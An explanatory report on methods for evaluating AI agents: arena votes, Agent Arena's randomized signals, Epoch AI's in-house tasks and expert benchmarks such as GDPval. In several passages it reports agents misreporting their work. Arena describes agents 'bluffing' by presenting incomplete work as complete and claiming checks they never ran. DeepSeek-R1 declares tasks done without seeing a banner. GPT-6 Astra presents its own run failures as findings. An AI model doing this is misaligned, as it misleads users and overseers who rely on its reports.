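| UI-TARS-1.5 | 1092 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Operator | 1064 | 4 | 1 | 2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1023 | 5 | 4 | 4 |

The arena and OSWorld rankings of the five agents differ in the order of only one of the ten possible pairs. UI-TARS-1.5 beats Claude 3.7 Sonnet on OSWorld but trails it by 48 points in the arena. That lead gives Claude 3.7 Sonnet a 57% chance of winning a vote and is only slightly larger than the margin of error of about 42 points. The researchers' figure shows a second reversal because it places Operator above UI-TARS-1.5 in the arena, while their leaderboard places Operator below. The figure may come from an earlier set of votes.

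The arena ranking differs more from the rankings on the two browsing benchmarks. Both benchmarks place Claude 3.7 Sonnet below UI-TARS-1.5 and Operator, but arena users preferred it to either. This one agent therefore accounts for most of the reversals in the table.

CoAct-1, which the five-agent comparison omits, is a stronger example. It writes code and calls software tools as well as clicking on the screen. It completed 60.1% of the tasks on OSWorld-Verified, the best result at the time, but came fifth in the arena, where users marked 41.8% of its runs correct. Even with only 110 votes, its 124-point deficit to Claude Sonnet 4 is unlikely to be due to chance. Wang and colleagues found that it was competitive on technical jobs such as fixing code but often chose the wrong tool on everyday tasks.

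The choice of agents may also make disagreement between the arena and the benchmarks look more common than it is. Four of the five agents compared are the arena's top four, and agents of similar ability are the most likely to be ranked in a different order. The researchers also retired any agent that users marked correct in fewer than 10% of its first 100 votes. With very weak agents included, the arena and the benchmarks would probably agree more often, because both would rank those agents at the bottom.

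Where the rankings differ, the tasks, judges and step limit also differ, and sometimes the harness does too. The step limit alone may matter a good deal. When the researchers cut 100 pairs of recordings to their first 15 steps and collected new votes, the new ratings had a correlation of 0.71 with the original ones, where 1 would mean an identical order.

### Tasks like and unlike OSWorld

One analysis isolates the effect of the tasks. Wang and colleagues sampled 1,000 user requests and had a language model compare each with OSWorld's tasks. The model classed 207 as similar and 793 as different. The researchers checked the classification by hand, then calculated separate ratings for the two groups. Users judged both groups on the same platform, so a difference in ratings between the groups can't come from scripts scoring one and people scoring the other.

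Claude 3.7 Sonnet came first in both groups, while UI-TARS-1.5 did better on the tasks that resembled OSWorld, consistent with its second place on that benchmark. This suggests that the choice of tasks explains part of the difference in rankings, but the evidence is limited. The analysis shows seven agents, and if only those took part, each would have appeared in about 60 of the 207 comparisons. That implies a margin of error of roughly 90 points, nearly twice the gap by which UI-TARS-1.5 trails Claude 3.7 Sonnet on the full leaderboard.

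If most requests are unlike OSWorld's tasks, the benchmark covers only a small part of what these users wanted. But the model could answer only "similar" or "not similar", and the instruction defined "similar" as very similar to some OSWorld task. A request could use the same application and skills as an OSWorld task and still be labeled "not similar".

The researchers also compared the wording and topics of the tasks across benchmarks:

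- **Length.** Arena requests average about 17 words, shorter than those in the other benchmarks.
- **Vagueness.** The arena's requests scored almost twice as high on unigram perplexity, which the researchers use as a measure of ambiguity. This measure rises when a text contains uncommon words, so it is a poor guide to vagueness. The random password in the PDF request would raise it, although that request was quite specific.
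- **Open-endedness.** A language model judged whether each task had several valid outcomes. This is closer to the idea of vagueness, and the arena had more such tasks. However, the published chart shows counts, and the arena has about six times as many tasks as OSWorld, so part of the difference may simply reflect its size.
- **Topics.** The researchers converted each request into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then plotted the requests on a two-dimensional map. The arena's requests covered a wider area and formed fewer tight clusters.
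- **Steps.** Successful arena runs were longer than the reference solutions in OSWorld and WebVoyager. These are different things, since agents take steps that a reference solution doesn't need. In the PDF example, 13 of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 36 steps only took a screenshot.

Together these comparisons are good evidence that the arena covers more varied requests than OSWorld does. They don't establish that its mix of tasks matches ordinary computer use. Users asked an agent to find information in about 42% of requests and to create or edit content in 31%, but they knew they were testing an agent on a borrowed computer, and the prepared desktops may have suggested tasks to them.

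### BrowserArena

*BrowserArena* describes a smaller platform for agents that use the live web. Its developers paid people on Prolific to submit tasks, compare two agents and comment on the agents' individual steps. This typically took about 35 minutes per person. The developers approved 213 responses, but outages, logging problems and invalid answers left only 109 usable, from 98 people.

Participants chose the subject of their tasks, but the developers required each task to involve visiting and using websites. The instructions therefore excluded questions that a chatbot or a page of search results could answer. One accepted request was to find the last train that day from Cardiff Central to Barry Docks.

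All five models ran in the same browser harness, which makes it easier to attribute differences to the models. DeepSeek-R1, the only one that could not process images, ranked first. It could still use websites because the harness gave every model a numbered list of the page's links, buttons and other elements. The other four also received screenshots.

This surprising result may be due to chance. Each model took part in about 44 comparisons on average, so the ratings have margins of error of around 100 points. The votes suggest that a text-only model could compete with the others in this harness, but there are far too few to show that it was the best.

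### Turning complaints into fixed tests

The comments on individual steps may be more useful than the ranking. Before each step, the agent stated what it intended to do, and participants marked whether the step achieved that aim and explained any failure. Developers can use these marks to find where an agent went wrong, which they can't learn from a single vote for the better agent at the end.

To find recurring problems, BrowserArena gave 218 sets of comments to a language model, apparently one set for each agent's run. The model proposed four short descriptions for each set, and a program grouped similar descriptions. BrowserArena then kept the descriptions that best helped another model predict the original comments. A second tool produced much the same list.

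The results still needed human judgment, because many of the descriptions, such as "Concise task structure" and "Goal completion without failures", were not failures. The developers selected three problems: CAPTCHAs, pop-up banners, and agents going straight to a web address when a search might have worked better. One version of the analysis linked CAPTCHAs to 15 of the 218 sets, and another linked failures with cookie banners to 12. Counts this small can show that a problem exists but not how models differ in handling it.

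The developers therefore created a larger set of tasks for each problem. For CAPTCHAs, they used 220 tasks, most of them written by a language model, on a travel website that reliably blocked their agents. The models responded in widely different ways, and o4-mini tried the greatest variety of approaches.

For pop-ups, a model wrote 80 tasks on the BBC's website, which displayed a privacy banner. Another model then read the agents' trajectories and recorded what had happened:

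| Model | Noticed the banner | Closed it after noticing | Declared the task complete |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 100% | 7.5% | 2.5% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 98.8% | 17.7% | 3.8% |
| o4-mini | 91.3% | 17.8% | 23.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 53.8% | 4.7% | 7.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0% | – | 53.8% |

*BrowserArena* treats DeepSeek-R1's result as misleading because the model reported success without noticing the banner. If so, false reports of success might also have won it some votes. But the test recorded only whether an agent said it had finished, and nobody checked the answers. DeepSeek-R1 was reading the page's code, which may still contain text that a banner covers on the screen, so some of its answers may have been correct. A grader that compared the headlines an agent reported with those on the page would have shown which answers were correct.

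The third set did not reproduce the problem users had complained about. The developers gave each model 100 trivia questions to see whether it would answer from memory or go directly to Wikipedia. The models did one or the other in only 10 of the 500 runs. They searched Google in most of the others, and 62 runs failed. The users' complaint may still have been justified, but trivia questions were evidently the wrong way to test it.

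These targeted task sets combine some strengths of both designs. Users find problems that a benchmark maker might not think of, and every model then attempts the same tasks often enough to reveal differences. But task sets that run on live websites can go out of date quickly. If the BBC removes its banner, the 80 tasks will no longer test how agents handle banners. *BrowserArena* also acknowledges that the failures may be specific to its harness.

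Kovuru and Jannu propose a more controlled method. Their system would save the computer's state from before a failed run, remove personal data from the request, and build a grader for that failure. It would then check the new task by replaying the original run, which must fail again, and a correct run, which must pass. They give an illustrative estimate that the process could take about 22 minutes, but report no results from real failures.

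The difficult part is building the grader. When an agent delivers a wrong result, the system would base the grader on the final state of a run that someone judged correct, if there is one. This could repeat a fault that audits found in SWE-bench, where tests written around one solution rejected other valid ones. Replaying the one successful run would not reveal this fault, so a reviewer would also need to test the grader on several different correct answers.

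### Newer platforms

DSArena applies the paired vote to longer pieces of work. Users upload a dataset and a question, and two agents each produce a full report with charts, tables and code. Over four months, Sun and colleagues collected 2,038 votes from 779 users on 12 models, all run in the same harness. Claude Opus 5 led with a rating of 1858, followed by GPT-5.6 Sol with 1725. The 95% interval for this 133-point gap is about 73 to 196, so the lead is much clearer than the one at the top of Computer Agent Arena.

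Unlike Computer Agent Arena, DSArena lets the user choose one of the two models. It hides which report came from that model until after the vote, but the choice may still affect the ranking. If people request the most famous models for their hardest problems, those models will be compared on a different mix of tasks from the others. The Bradley–Terry model adjusts for the strength of opponents but not for differences in the mix of tasks.

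The votes also raise doubts about how well people can judge a long report. Of the 1,751 votes with reasons attached, 60.9% cited completeness and 48.5% cited accuracy. Reports with more figures and tables won more often, as did those that took longer to produce, even after Sun and colleagues adjusted for which models were competing. In 37 comparisons, all three language models used as judges rated one report more correct and the other better in its figures. Users chose the more correct report in only 40.5% of these cases. The sample is small, and the language models' ratings of correctness could be wrong. Still, someone who asks an agent for a statistical analysis may be unable to spot a mistake in the statistics but can easily see good charts.

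The preference for slower work seems to conflict with Computer Agent Arena, where run time hardly mattered. One possible reason is that a longer analysis usually gives the user more to read, while extra clicks add nothing to a finished desktop task. Users did sometimes stop a slow agent after its rival had finished, and in 80.6% of those cases they did so within ten minutes. The preference for longer runs comes from comparisons that ended in a vote.

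On Code Arena, run by Arena, two anonymous models each build a website from the user's prompt, and the user can try both sites before voting instead of relying on a recording. *Interaction-as-a-Judge* (2026) released 6,858 of these comparisons with the agents' trajectories. The researchers kept only votes from people who spent one to ten minutes using the sites, and removed all ties. The time limits screen out careless votes, but removing ties makes the data less useful for estimating how often two agents are equally good.

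Publishing past votes lets others repeat an analysis but does not let a new agent join the ranking. *LitReview Arena* (2026), which compares agents that write literature reviews, notes that live platforms are expensive to run with experts and hard to reproduce because users' questions change. Its developers therefore turned experts' votes into a fixed, versioned dataset. A new agent can attempt the same questions, but no expert has compared its answers with the old ones. The developers supply an automatic evaluator to make these comparisons, so the new agent's score depends on how well the evaluator predicts experts' preferences.

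## Scores drawn from the everyday use of agents

Few people would take time from their own work to compare two agents side by side on a two-hour job. Agent Arena, which Arena launched in June 2026, gives each user a single agent and calculates scores from what happens during the session.

The user describes a job and uploads any files. A model then works on it with tools such as web search, an image generator and an isolated computer where it can write files and run commands. The platform picks the model at random and, according to Arena, keeps its name hidden even after the user gives feedback. Some sessions last for hundreds of turns.

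### The signals and how they changed

At launch, Arena ranked agents by averaging their scores on five "signals". It revised two of these in the autumn. The Agent Arena Index, introduced on November 18, averages four signals with equal weights. One signal in each version concerns Bash, a program that runs typed commands.

| Signal at launch | How it worked in June 2026 | What happened to it |
|---|---|---|
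| Confirmed success | The user's last click on "approve" or "disapprove" decides whether a task succeeded | Renamed Task Completion |
| Praise vs. complaint | A task succeeds if explicit praise ("looks great") outnumbers explicit complaints ("this is broken") | Kept |
| Steerability | The share of corrections after which the user accepts the agent's fix | Now covers every turn that Arena can judge |
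| Bash recovery | The number of further commands an agent needs after its own error before one works | Replaced by Bash Reliability, which counts errors per command |
| Tool hallucination | A task fails if the agent calls a tool that does not exist | Left out of the November index |

Both revisions correct the same mistake. The old steerability score covered only the turns on which a user had corrected the agent, so needing fewer corrections did not raise an agent's score. Suppose that over 1,000 turns one agent needs 50 corrections and makes 30 of them satisfactorily, while another needs 10 and makes 5. The first would score 60% and the second 50%, even though the first left 20 mistakes unresolved and the second only 5. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* acknowledges that the old score hid an advantage of the newest models, which need correcting less often.

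Bash recovery likewise ignored sessions without errors. It also counted any later successful command as a recovery, even one unrelated to the original failure. The simple rules for detecting errors sometimes counted a search with no results as a failure, so Arena replaced them with a model judge. Many models' scores shifted as a result. The June and November rankings therefore can't be compared directly, and the same is true of scores on two versions of a fixed benchmark. Arena has promised to publish past scores recalculated under both new definitions.

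### From sessions to scores

Random assignment gives every model, on average, the same mix of people and opening requests, which avoids the bias that can arise when users choose a model themselves, as on DSArena.

For each signal, Arena estimates a model's treatment effect, which is how much better or worse sessions turn out with that model than with a model picked at random from the whole list:

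effect of a model = its average outcome − the mean of all the models' average outcomes

For example, suppose three models have success rates of 60%, 54% and 48%. The mean is 54%, so their effects are +6, 0 and −6 points. If a fourth model joins with a success rate of 30%, the mean falls to 48%, and the effects become +12, +6, 0 and −18. The first three models appear to have improved by 6 points, although their success rates are the same.

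The gaps between the original three models are the same as before, so models can be compared within one edition of the ranking. A single model's score can't be tracked from month to month in the same way because, as Arena tells readers, scores can shift when a model joins.

The baseline usually gives each model equal weight, however many sessions it received. Otherwise, a model could look worse because the platform used it a lot. If the 60% model in the first example handled 80% of sessions and the other two 10% each, 58.2% of all sessions would succeed, and the best model's lead over the average would shrink from 6 points to 1.8. Arena also gives recent sessions more weight, so the ranking reflects the models now on the platform.

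The same method could measure other parts of an agent. If the platform picked the model and the set of tools separately at random, it could estimate the effect of each. So far, Arena has ranked only the main model that decides which tools to call.

Arena may automatically switch to another model if a response seems likely to fail and leave the session unusable, which complicates the comparison. Drug trials often face a similar problem when patients change treatment, and they usually count each patient in the group to which they were first assigned. Doing the same here would mean counting a switched session against the first model. Crediting the second model or dropping the session would make unreliable models look better.

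### Reading the index

The August 13 ranking by Arena (2026) covers 49 models and 1,793,983 sessions, or about 37,000 per model. With so many sessions, chance matters much less than it did on Computer Agent Arena, although sessions by the same heavy user are not independent. Claude Opus 5 led with a "net improvement" of 12.19%. This figure averages five different kinds of outcome, so it doesn't mean that the model completed 12 more tasks in every hundred than the average model.

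In November, Arena replaced these percentages with points. Arena's *Coding Index* (2026), a separate ranking for programming work, covers 69 models and 1,064,228 sessions. Here are five of the models as of November 22:

| Model and effort setting | Index | Task Completion score | Median cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Max) | 1,487 | 1,338 | $33.11 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (Max) | 1,380 | 1,334 | $8.60 |
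| Claude Sonnet 5.5 (Max) | 1,329 | 1,346 | $8.38 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (High) | 1,291 | 1,293 | $2.17 |
| GPT-6.1 Terra (Max) | 1,275 | 1,237 | $1.65 |

Claude Fable 5.2 leads the index by 107 points, but the three Claude models score almost the same on Task Completion. If the index is a plain average of its four signals, Fable averages about 1,537 on the other three, compared with 1,323 for Sonnet. A buyer who mainly wants users to confirm that the job is done would have little reason to pay four times as much for Fable, but the higher price might be justified for someone who expects to correct the agent often.

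Arena found that some models with low list prices cost more in practice, because they take more steps or users need more turns to get what they want. A fixed benchmark can count the extra steps, but it can count the extra turns only if it includes a real or simulated user.

### What people ask agents to do

In one week around the launch, Arena recorded 160,480 tasks. These were the largest categories:

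| Type of task | Share |
|---|---|
| Writing code | 17.5% |
| Research and looking things up | 10.8% |
| Planning and brainstorming | 10.6% |
| Work with images and video | 10.2% |
| Creating documents | 9.1% |
| Debugging code | 8.9% |

Writing and debugging code made up 26.4% of tasks, so programming benchmarks such as SWE-Bench Pro cover only a minority of the kinds of work these users wanted done. Planning and brainstorming were more common than debugging, but a program can't easily check whether a plan is good. The makers of a fixed benchmark choose how many tasks of each kind to include, so those counts don't show how often users want each kind. They could use shares like these to weight their results.

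In most sessions, users handed over a whole job in their opening message. After seeing the first response, they took back control far more often than they gave the agent more freedom. A benchmark that gives one instruction and then leaves the agent alone therefore tests only the start of a typical session. In about 32% of recent sessions, the model read at least 128,000 tokens (short pieces of text) in its final turn, roughly the length of a novel. In about a quarter of sessions, the agent used no tools, so some of this "agent" use was probably ordinary conversation.

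People's requests also depend on what the product can do. Arena added support for GitHub projects in August and announced connections to Gmail, Google Drive and other services in October, so June's figures probably understate how much people want help with their email or existing software.

### Limits of random assignment

Random assignment shows which model works better for Arena's users on Arena's platform. Visitors to a site known for ranking AI models may be more technical than most office workers, and they may avoid uploading confidential files. Since August, Arena has offered separate rankings by type of work, which helps a buyer whose work differs from the average. The buyer may still use a different harness from Arena's. Arena tested 21 combinations of models and coding harnesses and found that the choice of harness could greatly affect cost even when success rates were similar.

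Users can also approve incorrect work. In its launch analysis, Arena describes agents "bluffing", or presenting incomplete work as complete when they could have pointed out what was missing. Its later Alignment Index compares 27 models over 90,000 sessions, and Arena reports that even leading models sometimes claimed to have made checks they never performed. A user who believes such a claim has good reason to click "approve". The Alignment Index measures false claims of completion, but it doesn't count toward the main ranking. Bash Reliability doesn't depend on the user's opinion, but a command can run without errors and still do the wrong thing.

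Another problem is that many users may never click either button. Random assignment makes the people who start sessions comparable, but the people who give feedback may differ from one agent to another. Suppose two agents each complete 600 of 1,000 tasks. With the first, users click on 30% of tasks whether the result is good or bad, which gives 180 approvals, 120 disapprovals and a score of 60%. With the second, half of the users who would have disapproved get frustrated and leave without clicking, which gives 180 approvals, 60 disapprovals and a score of 75%. As in the steerability problem, the score covers only occasions that the agent helped to select. Publishing the share of tasks with feedback for each model would show whether this problem is serious.

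Users may also adapt their requests to the agent. They don't know which model they have, so the model can't affect their first request, but it can affect later ones. Suppose two agents have 100 sessions each, and one completes 70% of first tasks while the other completes 60%. Impressed users give the better agent 60 more tasks, which are harder, and it completes 40% of them. The weaker agent gets 20 more, which are easy, and completes 60%. If every task counts equally, the better agent scores 59% and the weaker one 60%. Scoring only the first task in each session would avoid this problem but ignore much of the long, iterative work that makes the data valuable.

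### Criticism of Arena's vote-based rankings

Agent Arena doesn't use paired votes, but the criticism of Arena's older rankings is relevant to it because the same company collects the data, chooses the method and publishes the results.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* argued in 2025 that Chatbot Arena favored large companies, which could privately test many versions of a model and publish only the best result. Meta tested 27 versions before releasing Llama 4. The paper also found that the same model could receive different scores when submitted twice.

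Arena replied that the two scores, 1069 and 1054, each had a margin of error of about 20 points or more. It is right that a 15-point difference could easily be due to chance, but private testing benefits companies partly because of this randomness. If scores have a standard error of 12 points, the best of ten identical submissions will on average score about 18 points too high. New votes after release would gradually correct this error if the published score relies on them, but they would not remove a real advantage that a company gained by choosing the version that best suited Arena's voters.

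Arena also denied favoring big companies in testing before release and said it treats models fairly. Both sides could be partly right, because equal rules still benefit the companies with the most versions to test.

Votes can be biased even when companies don't try to influence them. Starting in March 2026, Arena turned 10% of its ordinary one-model chats into comparisons between two models. Arena found that voters in these comparisons favored the model on the left. Models also had an advantage if they came from the same company as the model that had written the earlier part of the conversation. Arena added a term for each bias to its rating formula so that neither one raises a model's rating. It could do this only because it had recorded the position of each answer and which model wrote the earlier conversation.

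According to Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, the ranking code is open source, and Arena releases a fraction of its data. Other researchers can test the calculation, but they can't confirm that the full data would produce the published ranking. This limit matters more now that Arena is a large business, valued at $3.1 billion in its latest funding round, according to the company. Arena also offers Max, a system that chooses a model for each request, and promotes it by its performance in Agent Arena. These commercial interests are a good reason to want independent checks, though they aren't evidence of bias.

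### Automated scores for new models

Human votes on a new model take time to accumulate. In July 2026, Arena introduced AutoEval, which automatically rates new models on real tasks in the meantime. Arena describes these ratings as calibrated, meaning adjusted to match human results.

AutoEval can only be calibrated on models that people have already judged, so it is probably least reliable for a model that behaves unlike its predecessors, which may be the kind people are most curious about. If the automatic grader is a language model, it may also favor its own responses. In a separate study, Arena found that model judges preferred their own responses 70% more often than humans did. An early AutoEval rating is best treated as a forecast of the human score, and Arena could show how accurate these forecasts are by publishing them beside the human scores once people have voted.

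### Turning sessions into fixed tests

Live sessions can't be rerun, so an agent released in December can't attempt November's tasks with November's users. Product makers can instead turn their logs into fixed tests, as Koc and colleagues did with ShellBench. Developers can run such a test before releasing an agent to users.

The conversation is harder to preserve. Suppose a user asks for a chart, sees the result and writes, "No, use the other column." That reply makes sense only because the original agent chose the wrong column. If a new agent chooses the right column and then receives the saved reply, it is being told to make a mistake.

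The test's maker could keep only the opening request, but this would leave out the corrections and changes of plan that are common in real sessions. A simulated user could respond to whatever the new agent does, but the results would depend on how realistically the simulated user behaves. The maker could also start each new agent just after the correction, with the faulty chart already in place. This would test how well an agent repairs another agent's mistake, but not whether it would have made the mistake itself.

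## Tests made from an organisation's or profession's own work

An employer that tests agents on its own work can hold them to the standard it applies to its staff. Epoch AI did this three times in 2026, starting with one researcher's informal trial. Other groups have turned work from whole professions into fixed benchmarks.

### Anson Ho's three tasks

Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026) describes what happened when Anson Ho, a senior researcher there, tried in February to get agents to do three jobs that people at Epoch AI had already done. Ho picked jobs that he expected to be fairly hard for AI, spent 30 to 60 minutes on each, and counted a job as done only if he would use the result himself. More effort would probably have improved the agents' results, but he wanted to test them the way he normally uses them.

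One job was to rebuild the website for GATE, Epoch AI's economic model of automation, which has more than forty parameters. Ho gave Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, the academic paper, the existing site, a description of the graphs and the range of each parameter. It quickly produced a working site, but many of the predictions were far from the original's. In the main scenario, for example, world output grew much less. The site also couldn't compare two sets of parameters. A visitor who had never seen the original might not have noticed either problem.

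Ho also asked Claude Opus 4.5 to write an article that he had already published, on how well people had forecast AI progress in 2025. He supplied the survey questions and results, and pointed to earlier articles as a guide to style. The first draft had no graphs or links, left out some of the questions, and explained one poor forecast with unsupported claims. Colleagues usually comment on Ho's own drafts, so he gave Claude two rounds of feedback, with about forty comments in total. The next versions had graphs and links but also new mistakes, and Ho decided he would rather rewrite the article from scratch.

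The last job was to move a finished article from Google Docs to Epoch AI's website and to Substack, a newsletter service. This takes Ho about two hours. Claude, working through a browser extension, failed to copy the whole text at once, so it read the article one screenshot at a time. OpenAI's ChatGPT Atlas copied the main text to Substack but left out some footnotes and made up the others. Its cursor also hovered over the button that would have sent the garbled article to more than ten thousand subscribers, a risk that using a dummy newsletter would have removed.

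Ho thought the agents had a 10% chance of managing the website by the end of 2026, a 5% chance of writing the article and a 10% chance of publishing it. He expected the chance of each to reach 50% between late 2027 and early 2029. For the website, he could use a trend from METR, a research group that measures how long a software task can be before agents fail at it half the time. He knew of no such trend for writing articles, so he had to guess. Benchmark trends are also a poor basis for forecasting work that differs from the benchmark's tasks. For publishing, Ho noted that METR's figures are 40 to 100 times shorter when agents have to work through a screen, so an agent that can handle a five-hour software task might manage only three to eight minutes of on-screen work.

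Agents have since become much better at using a screen. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, whose tasks take people nearly as long as Ho's publishing job. His forecast therefore looks cautious, but someone would have to test the model on that job to know whether it could publish the article.

Ho chose the three jobs for their difficulty, so the results can't show how much of his work an agent could do. He also wrote the instructions and judged the results himself, and he gave rounds of feedback only on the article. The details of what went wrong are more useful than the score of zero out of three, because they could help someone decide whether to give an agent better data, a different tool or more feedback.

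### The Epoch Automation Reports

In October, Epoch AI expanded Ho's trial into the Epoch Automation Reports. According to Mantell and Stewart, six models attempted 11 tasks in five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centers, and research design. Each model got about the same context a new employee would get, along with its own workspace and Google account. It had one attempt at each task and no human help.

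*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) used a rubric instead of Ho's overall impression. According to the paper, the rubric's items are those on which Epoch AI would judge an employee's work, and a score of 100% would mean a model could take over the task. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra had the highest average scores, both 65%. Epoch AI would have rejected or sent back every one of these pieces of work if a person had submitted it.

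In one task, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models. It set their output limit too low, so 22% of runs could not return an answer, and then presented these failures as a key finding about the models. The report could earn credit under a rubric for running the experiment, making charts and writing clearly, even though its main conclusion was wrong. In a design task, Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch AI's style but still produced a cluttered graph, whereas a staff designer had made a simple one.

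The employee standard is strict because the models had to meet a standard for finished work on their first attempt, whereas new employees can ask questions and Ho's articles improve through colleagues' comments. This is a fair test of whether Epoch AI can leave a model alone with a task, but it doesn't show that employees would score 100% under the same conditions. Only a comparison with unaided humans, like the research office's, could show that.

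Epoch AI published another round on November 17. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) reports that none of six recent models met the employee standard on any task, though two Claude models reached contractor level in analysing a data center. On research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas, keep their first attempts and overlook the key findings. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%.

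### A 17-point gap between two similar models

These two models are roughly level on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one number. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in the November 11 issue of *The Epoch Brief*, report that Fable 5.2 set a record score of 174 on the index. If the index were a good predictor of how well models do Epoch AI's own work, the two should have done about equally well on it.

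Chance could account for part of the gap. The less Fable 5.2's lead varies from task to task, the more convincing its 17-point average is. If the November round had 11 tasks, like October's, and the standard deviation of the lead is below about 25 points, chance alone would produce an average this large less than 5% of the time. But tasks in the same area probably favor the same model. If the lead depends mainly on the area, the five areas provide only five independent results, and the standard deviation would have to be below about 14 points.

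When a model attempts each task only once, chance failures can also distort its score. If a model that usually scores 82% delivers an unreadable file on two of 11 tasks and gets nothing for them, its average drops to 67%. An employer could rerun those two tasks to see whether such failures are common or were bad luck.

People graded the work by hand, so their preferences affect the scores. With 20 items per task, a marker who gives one model the benefit of the doubt on two of them adds 10 points to its score. Hiding the models' names would help, although someone who uses both models every day may recognize their writing. If a strict marker graded all of GPT-6.2 Astra's work and a lenient one graded all of Fable 5.2's, the gap in scores would partly reflect how strict the markers were.

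The index is uncertain, though Epoch AI's *Our latest work* notes that a new statistical method, introduced in early November, gives better-justified estimates of that uncertainty. Even so, a 17-point gap is a good reason for Epoch AI to try Fable 5.2 before GPT-6.2 Astra on its own tasks. The gap is weak evidence that another research group should do the same, and it doesn't show that the index is wrong about the average over many kinds of work.

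### Why 65% of a rubric is not 65% of the work

A rubric item can take a person anywhere from five minutes to two days. Hong and colleagues suggest that models may be scoring points on the easier items, since they can propose promising research directions but struggle to design experiments to test them.

Suppose a report takes an employee ten hours, and a model's draft meets 13 of 20 rubric items, or 65%. Those 13 items cover the data tables, charts and layout, which would have taken the employee three hours. The other seven cover the analysis and interpretation, which take seven hours. If checking the draft takes an hour, the employee spends eight hours in total and saves 20% of the time. If finding out why the analysis is wrong takes another two hours, the total is ten hours, the same as without the model.

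The share of work that needs no correction can also stay near zero for a long time and then rise quickly. If a task has 20 rubric items and a model has an independent 65% chance of meeting each one, it will meet all 20 about once in 5,500 attempts. At 95% per item, it will do so in 36% of attempts, and at 99%, in 82%. Real mistakes tend to occur together, so the change would be less abrupt, but a model's rubric score could still rise a long way before an employer could stop checking its work.

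Epoch AI removed a basic chart task from the evaluation because Fable 5.1 produces an acceptable chart on the first try most of the time, though not always. It now partly automates that step. This is sensible, since a bad chart is easy to spot and replace. Research findings that were right most of the time would be much less useful, because checking a finding may take as long as producing it.

Automating every current task would not necessarily automate the job either. Ho gives the example of Epoch AI's podcast, for which staff write questions in advance. If a model wrote better questions, the hard part would become asking good follow-ups during the conversation, a task that the old list might not include.

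### Comparing scores after a task is solved

Removing solved tasks keeps an evaluation useful for finding what models can't do, but it makes scores harder to compare over time because the average falls even if the models haven't changed, as in the research office's suite.

The removals also affect the main result, that models failed every task. If Epoch AI removes every task that a model can do to the required standard, existing models will fail all the remaining tasks, however many have been removed. A new model could still pass one, so the failures of Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra are real evidence about those models. But the result would be easier to interpret alongside the number of tasks already removed.

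The rubrics may change too. Epoch AI advertised a job running such evaluations, and the duties include updating the tasks and rubrics as AI improves. The leading Claude model scored 65% in October and its successor scored 82% in November, while OpenAI's leading model scored 65% both times. Unless the tasks, rubrics and markers' standards stayed the same, readers can't safely conclude that Anthropic improved its model a lot in a month and OpenAI didn't. If any of these changed, Epoch AI could run the October models on the November tasks, or compare scores on the tasks that the two rounds share.

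### Collections that experts write and then freeze

A few larger benchmarks use professionals' work from many employers. OpenAI's GDPval, published in 2025, uses tasks that experienced professionals created from their own work. The Remote Labor Index, by the Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI, uses freelance projects that clients had paid for. Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, built Agents' Last Exam from projects that experts had completed. The research firm SemiAnalysis worked with 14 specialized data suppliers to make the tasks in GDPx, which it released on November 1, 2026.

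| Benchmark | Tasks | Choice of work | Grading | Leading result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval | 1,320, of which 220 are public | 44 occupations in the nine sectors that contribute most to US GDP | Professionals in the same occupation compare the model's work with a person's | GPT-5.2 level with professionals by February 2026 |
| Remote Labor Index | 240 | Freelance projects in 23 fields | People compare the agent's work with the freelancer's | 16.1% of projects in July 2026 |
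| Agents' Last Exam | 1,490 | 55 occupations from the US government's list | Objective checks with no partial credit | 26.2% of tasks, reported in July 2026 |
| GDPx | 206 | 11 fields where SemiAnalysis expects the strongest models to matter most | Pass or fail in law and finance, with partial credit as an alternative | 19.3% in November 2026 |

The results in the table can't be ranked against each other, because the tests use different tasks and define success differently. In 2025, graders judged GPT-5's work as good as a professional's on about 40% of GDPval's tasks, but on only 1.7% of the Remote Labor Index's projects. In both benchmarks, human graders compared the model's work with a paid professional's, so the tasks and the harness probably explain most of the difference. GDPval's tasks come with a clear brief and the necessary files. The Remote Labor Index's projects may involve a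 3D model, an animation or a set of architectural drawings, and they took the original freelancers a median of 11.5 hours.

Success on GDPval also didn't lead to the changes some people expected. Ho writes that models had matched the professionals shortly after its release, while the economic effects of AI remained muted. He attributes this to benchmarks generally favoring neat, closed tasks, because their makers want to run them quickly and automatically. That explanation fits GDPval only partly, since people graded it. Florian Brand and Greg Burnham of Epoch AI give a better one in a February report listed by the Longterm Wiki. They conclude that the tasks in benchmarks of economic value are too self-contained to indicate full automation. Companies may also have been slow to adopt the models, in which case the muted effects would be weak evidence about GDPval's quality.

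### How the makers choose the work

OpenAI chose GDPval's occupations from the largest sectors of the economy. In *AI #172*, a newsletter by Zvi Mowshowitz, the Berkeley computer scientist Dawn Song explains that the occupations in Agents' Last Exam come from the US government's classification and exclude physical work. Both methods suit claims about the whole economy, but a few tasks may not represent an occupation well.

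Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, call this method a mistake. They expect AI's effects to be concentrated in a few fields, and point out that many tasks aren't worth the price of the strongest models. GDPx therefore includes chip design, biology, law and quantitative trading, and leaves out government and real estate. This is reasonable for someone who wants to follow the strongest models where they may matter most. But SemiAnalysis chose these fields based on its own forecast, so a rise in the GDPx score can't confirm that AI is having its largest effects there.

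Turning real work into a test also leaves out some kinds of work. The Berkeley team converted each finished project into a task with objective grading, which Song advertises as "No vibes. No human judges." This makes the results easier to reproduce, but projects whose quality is a matter of taste would be hard to convert. The Remote Labor Index can include logos and sound effects because people judge them. However, it has little ordinary office work, because companies rarely hire freelancers for tasks such as answering a colleague's email.

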